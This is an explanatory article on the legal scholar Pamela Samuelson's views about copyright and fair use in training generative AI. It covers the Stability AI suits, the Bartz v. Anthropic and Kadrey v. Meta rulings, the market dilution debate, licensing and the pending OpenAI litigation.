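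After Samuelson testified to Congress about the project in 2013, the writer David Newhoff complained that she had understated how hard it is to enforce copyright on the internet. His complaint is similar to Menell's objection, and it is better founded than the claim that she wants copyright to disappear.

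## What does she say about training AI on copyrighted works?

Samuelson thinks that copying works to train a generative AI model will often, but not always, be fair use. She set out her reasons in *Generative AI Meets Copyright*, an article published in the journal Science in July 2023. It dealt mainly with two lawsuits against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The stock photo agency Getty Images had brought one, and a group of artists had brought the other on behalf of many more. Samuelson concluded that Stability seemed to have "a reasonable chance of prevailing" on the copyright claims.

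That was a prediction about courts, as is much of what she has said on the subject since, but she also has opinions about what the law should be. She thinks judges should demand evidence of harm and should not give every developer and every author the same answer. She also thinks copyright is the wrong law for protecting people's jobs. But in a keynote in Boulder in November 2025, transcribed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), she said that copyright owners "have a point", because companies are making money from systems built on the owners' works and have not paid them.

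### Training data, models and outputs

Samuelson distinguishes between the works a developer copies, the model it builds from them, and what the model later produces, because each raises its own legal question. According to RightsTech's *Copyright and AI*, she called training data "a distinct object from the model" at a conference in February 2024.

A developer who gathers books or pictures as training data copies them, and so needs permission or a defence such as fair use. The developer's software then splits the works into small pieces called tokens, which in a text are words or parts of words, and measures which tokens tend to appear near or after others. The resulting model is a very large set of numbers. Samuelson regards the patterns among tokens as facts about the works, and copyright does not cover facts.

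An output infringes only if it takes a substantial amount of expression from a particular work. The artists suing Stability argued that every picture from Stable Diffusion infringes because it derives from theirs. Samuelson expected this claim to fail because a work doesn't infringe merely by being based on another, and copyright does not protect an artist's style. But even a lawfully trained model could produce an infringing picture of Mickey Mouse, especially if the same image appeared many times in its training data.

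Her account of what the model contains is the part of her argument most open to dispute. In 2023 she wrote that it was "factually and technically inaccurate" to say that Stable Diffusion contained copies of its training images. That is right for nearly all of the images, but researchers had already got the model to reproduce a few almost exactly. In Boulder she agreed with Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association that claims based on outputs can be stronger than claims based on training alone. She said it looks much more like infringement when an image generator produces recognisable cartoon characters.

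### A novel as training data

Suppose an AI company buys a romance novel, scans it and trains a chatbot on the text. The chatbot gets better at writing dialogue but never prints more than a few words of the book. The novelist sues, and the company claims fair use.

When a company trains AI on a novel, it uses the book for statistics about how the words fit together, not to entertain readers as the novelist intended. Samuelson calls this a non-expressive use and thinks it resembles Google's copying of books to build a search index, which courts found highly transformative. The company's commercial motive counts against it, but usually less when the purpose is transformative.

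The nature of the work favours the novelist, because fiction is close to the core of what copyright protects, but Samuelson says this factor rarely decides a case. The amount taken also seems to weigh against the company, which copied the whole book, but courts ask whether the purpose required copying that much. A developer can argue that training requires copying whole books, as Google's index did.

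In *Fair Use Defenses in Disruptive Technology Cases* (2024), a UCLA Law Review article based on a lecture she gave in November 2023, Samuelson predicts that the remaining factor, the effect on the market for the work, will probably decide the AI cases. The novelist could claim to have lost sales, but a chatbot that cannot reproduce the book does not replace it. The novelist could also claim a lost licence fee. Samuelson considers that argument circular when it rests only on the owner's willingness to sell a licence, because the company owes a fee only if its use was unfair. The novelist's last argument, known as market dilution, is that people will use the chatbot to write competing romances.

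On these facts, Samuelson's reading of the precedents favours the company. The result could change if the company had trained the chatbot to reproduce the novelist's prose. Samuelson thinks the fair use defence in *Sega v. Accolade* would have faltered if Accolade had wanted expression from Sega's games, and not just compatibility with Sega's console. Accolade's new games competed with Sega's, but the court saw this as competition that copyright is supposed to encourage.

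### What she takes from earlier technologies

Samuelson opened her Boulder keynote with a 1982 warning from David Ladd, then head of the Copyright Office, that copyright was under attack from machines that made copying easy. He was worried about photocopiers, video recorders and home taping of music. She concludes from the lawsuits over such machines that a large number of copies does not prove harm, and that courts are reluctant to act on speculation about future harm.

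She also sees an important difference between training copies and what she calls "consumptive copies". A person who tapes a film or downloads a song gets a whole copy to enjoy, which may replace a purchase. Training copies are used for statistical analysis, and users of the finished system generally never see them. On this view, generative AI is easier to defend than the video recorder was.

Critics dispute the comparison with Google Books. Charlesworth (2025), a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argues that the precedents on search engines and reverse engineering do not cover generative AI. A search index helps people find books, whereas a chatbot uses what it took from books to write new text. Law professors who backed the authors in *Kadrey v. Meta* argued that people already use books to learn how to write, so training a model on them has no new purpose.

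Law360's *Backers Of Meta, Authors Clash Over Fair Use In AI Training* reports that the authors' supporters also relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation. Warhol had made a silkscreen of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court held that the use was not fair because both pictures served the same commercial purpose, illustrating magazines. Samuelson accepts that the decision somewhat narrowed what counts as transformative, but she responds that Warhol's picture closely resembled the photograph, while most AI outputs do not closely resemble any one work.

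A questioner in Boulder said another difference was that Google's search tool pointed readers to the books, which could lead them to buy copies, while a chatbot generally does not. Samuelson did not answer this directly, but said courts should distinguish between kinds of work. Visual artists seem to her more at risk than programmers who had put their code online for free.

She made a similar point in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where a judge had rejected a fair use defence. Ross had trained a legal search tool on about 25,000 headnotes (short summaries of points in court rulings) from the Westlaw database. The judge compared choosing what to summarise to sculpting a block of marble. Samuelson and colleagues argued in a brief that any copyright in headnotes is very thin and that public access to the law matters more.

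### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled two days apart on whether companies could train language models on books. Samuelson compared the rulings in her column *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?* (2025).

| Issue | Judge Alsup, *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Judge Chhabria, *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of training | Highly transformative | Highly transformative |
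| Lost licence fees for training | Authors have no right to this market | Authors have no right to this market |
| Pirated copies | Keeping them in a library was unfair | They did not "move the needle" |
| Market dilution | "Science fiction" | A serious harm, if authors can prove it |
| Result | Training fair, pirated library unfair | Meta won because the authors lacked evidence of dilution |

Alsup held that Anthropic could train on the books, and that it could scan printed books it had bought and store the files. But Anthropic had also downloaded about seven million pirated books to build a library, and he found against it on all four factors for that use. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Samuelson's slides, *Generative AI* (2025), estimate that the settlement covers about 500,000 registered books, at roughly $3,000 each.

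The romance novelist's case would therefore have gone differently before Alsup if the company had downloaded her book from a pirate site. Chhabria pointed out that the Supreme Court has twice suggested that good or bad faith is irrelevant. In her column, Samuelson reports both positions without choosing between them. She calls the two rulings "mixed bags" and thinks *Bartz* is more encouraging for developers.

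Both judges said that the companies had chosen books because books are expressive and well written. This is awkward for Samuelson's account, because it is harder to call the use non-expressive if the quality of the prose makes a novel useful for training. She reports the finding but does not try to reconcile it with her view. The strongest reply is that a company can learn from good prose without reproducing it, as human writers do, but this is close to the comparison that the professors used against Meta.

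### Market dilution

Chhabria feared that people would use AI to produce countless books that copy nobody's expression but still take readers from human authors. He thought memoirs and famous novelists might be safe, but romances, gardening books and news articles could be swamped, and new writers would struggle to be noticed. He predicted that authors with evidence of this would often "decisively win the fourth factor".

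In May 2025 the Copyright Office had endorsed the same theory in a report that found some training uses fair and others unfair. President Trump's administration fired the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. Perlmutter has said she was fired because of the report's conclusions.

Samuelson objects partly because there is little evidence for dilution. She wrote that Chhabria's analysis is "built on one speculation after another". In Boulder she asked how a court could tell which romance novelists had lost readers to AI, and said nobody had the data to answer with confidence. The economist Abhishek Nagaraj, who spoke with her at Berkeley three days later, agreed that the evidence was scant. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (2026) reproduces their discussion.

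She also objects on principle. Copyright has generally protected authors against works that take their expression, and has encouraged everyone else to write new works. A novelist has never been able to sue other people for writing too many romances. This objection would hold even if researchers proved that AI books were reducing authors' incomes.

Chhabria answers that no precedent exists because no earlier technology could produce so many competing works so quickly. The wording of the law gives him some support, since the fourth factor concerns the effect of the use on the market for the work, and its text does not require the competing product itself to infringe. If copyright exists to encourage people to write, a court can reasonably ask whether a use will discourage them. Samuelson has the better argument from precedent, but Chhabria's theory is harder to dismiss than Alsup's phrase "science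 fiction" suggests.

She recognises that some people will lose work. Her research centre used to pay a design firm for conference logos, and she said that generative AI now does "a pretty good job" of making them. She said that "copyright is not a jobs program" and doubts that it can deal with the job losses, since AI threatens many office workers who are not authors.

### Licensing and remedies

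Under collective licensing, developers could train on everything and pay into a fund, and an organisation would divide the money among copyright owners. Samuelson finds the idea attractive and supports voluntary deals between companies. In February 2024, however, she said that a scheme covering all works was "impossible", and that its impossibility would end up favouring fair use.

The main difficulty she sees with paying copyright owners is how many there are. Anyone who has posted an original comment or photograph online may hold a copyright in it, and there is no reliable record of who these owners are. Even for a book, someone might have to read the publishing contract to learn whether the author or the publisher controls training rights. Finding billions of owners could cost more than the payments themselves, particularly if each owner was due only fifty cents. It is also unclear how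 much any one work adds to a model's value.

The United States has few systems for collective licensing outside music, and publishers and the Authors Guild think they would need an exemption from competition law to set prices together. Samuelson considers Congress too dysfunctional to create a compulsory licensing scheme. She also worries that a new licence requirement would protect the companies that had already trained their models for free, because later competitors would have to pay.

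The *Bartz* settlement weakens this argument for books, since it identified a large group of works and set a price for each. But it covers only registered books with ISBNs, which are a small part of what developers copy. Samuelson has also become more willing to admit that the argument sounds weak. In Boulder she said a company was not very persuasive when it claimed free use because it had copied billions of works, while someone who copied a few would have to pay.

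She pays close attention to what courts could order if developers lose. Courts can award $750 to $150,000 for each registered work without proof of loss, so damages for 500,000 books would total between $375 million and $75 billion. That helps explain why a company might settle even if it thought it could win on appeal.

Some plaintiffs also want courts to destroy models trained on infringing copies. Samuelson has said that copyright is the only existing law that could bring the generative AI industry "to its knees". She notes that judges may refuse to order destruction even if they find infringement, and that Judge Chhabria hinted he would prefer payment. Since 2023 she has warned that developers could move to countries with more permissive rules, first naming Israel and later adding Japan and Singapore.

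University researchers also train models on copyrighted works, and she thinks their fair use claims are stronger than the companies' because they are not selling anything. But the companies being sued have no reason to argue for a distinction that would make their own use look worse. A broad ruling against the companies could therefore harm researchers whom no judge had considered, and she has encouraged some researchers to file briefs.

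### The OpenAI litigation

The largest test is now in Manhattan, where a dozen cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of The New York Times and the Authors Guild, went to Judge Sidney Stein in April 2025. Both sides asked him in September 2026 to rule without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. The motions were still before him later that month. The law professor Matthew Sag notes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's decision will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

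The Authors Guild and the other plaintiffs want Stein to reject the fair use defence. They say OpenAI and Microsoft pirated books, copied them for training and traded them with each other "as currency". The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that a robust market for training licences already exists, so developers cannot say that paying is impracticable.

The US government has taken OpenAI's side. In a filing on 1 September, the United States (2026) warned that a mistaken view of fair use would hold back creative and scientific progress. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the government wants courts to judge training separately from outputs, much as Samuelson does. The government also rejects the market dilution theory. Sag reports its argument that Chhabria's remarks on the theory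 did not decide the case before him and that he made them without written submissions on it. The Justice Department's position conflicts with the Copyright Office's 2025 report, and Stein doesn't have to follow either.

Authors Alliance, whose board Samuelson chairs, filed a brief against dilution. According to Kang (2026) in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, it argued that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, a law professor at New York University, wrote a separate brief for the case under the title Samuelson and Sprigman.

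In February 2024 she had called the Times's complaint the most powerful of those filed by then. The newspaper already sold access to its archive for data analysis and had been negotiating a licence with OpenAI, which supported its claim of lost fees. It had also got OpenAI's system to produce passages from its articles. Samuelson thinks Stein may have to decide how much such outputs count if the newspaper obtained them with prompts that ordinary users would not write.

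Stein must follow the Second Circuit, whose precedents help both sides. That court approved Google's book search in 2015. In 1994, however, it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because Texaco could have bought a licence. Samuelson expects appeals courts to take up market dilution too. In November 2025 she estimated that resolving the AI cases would take five or even ten years.
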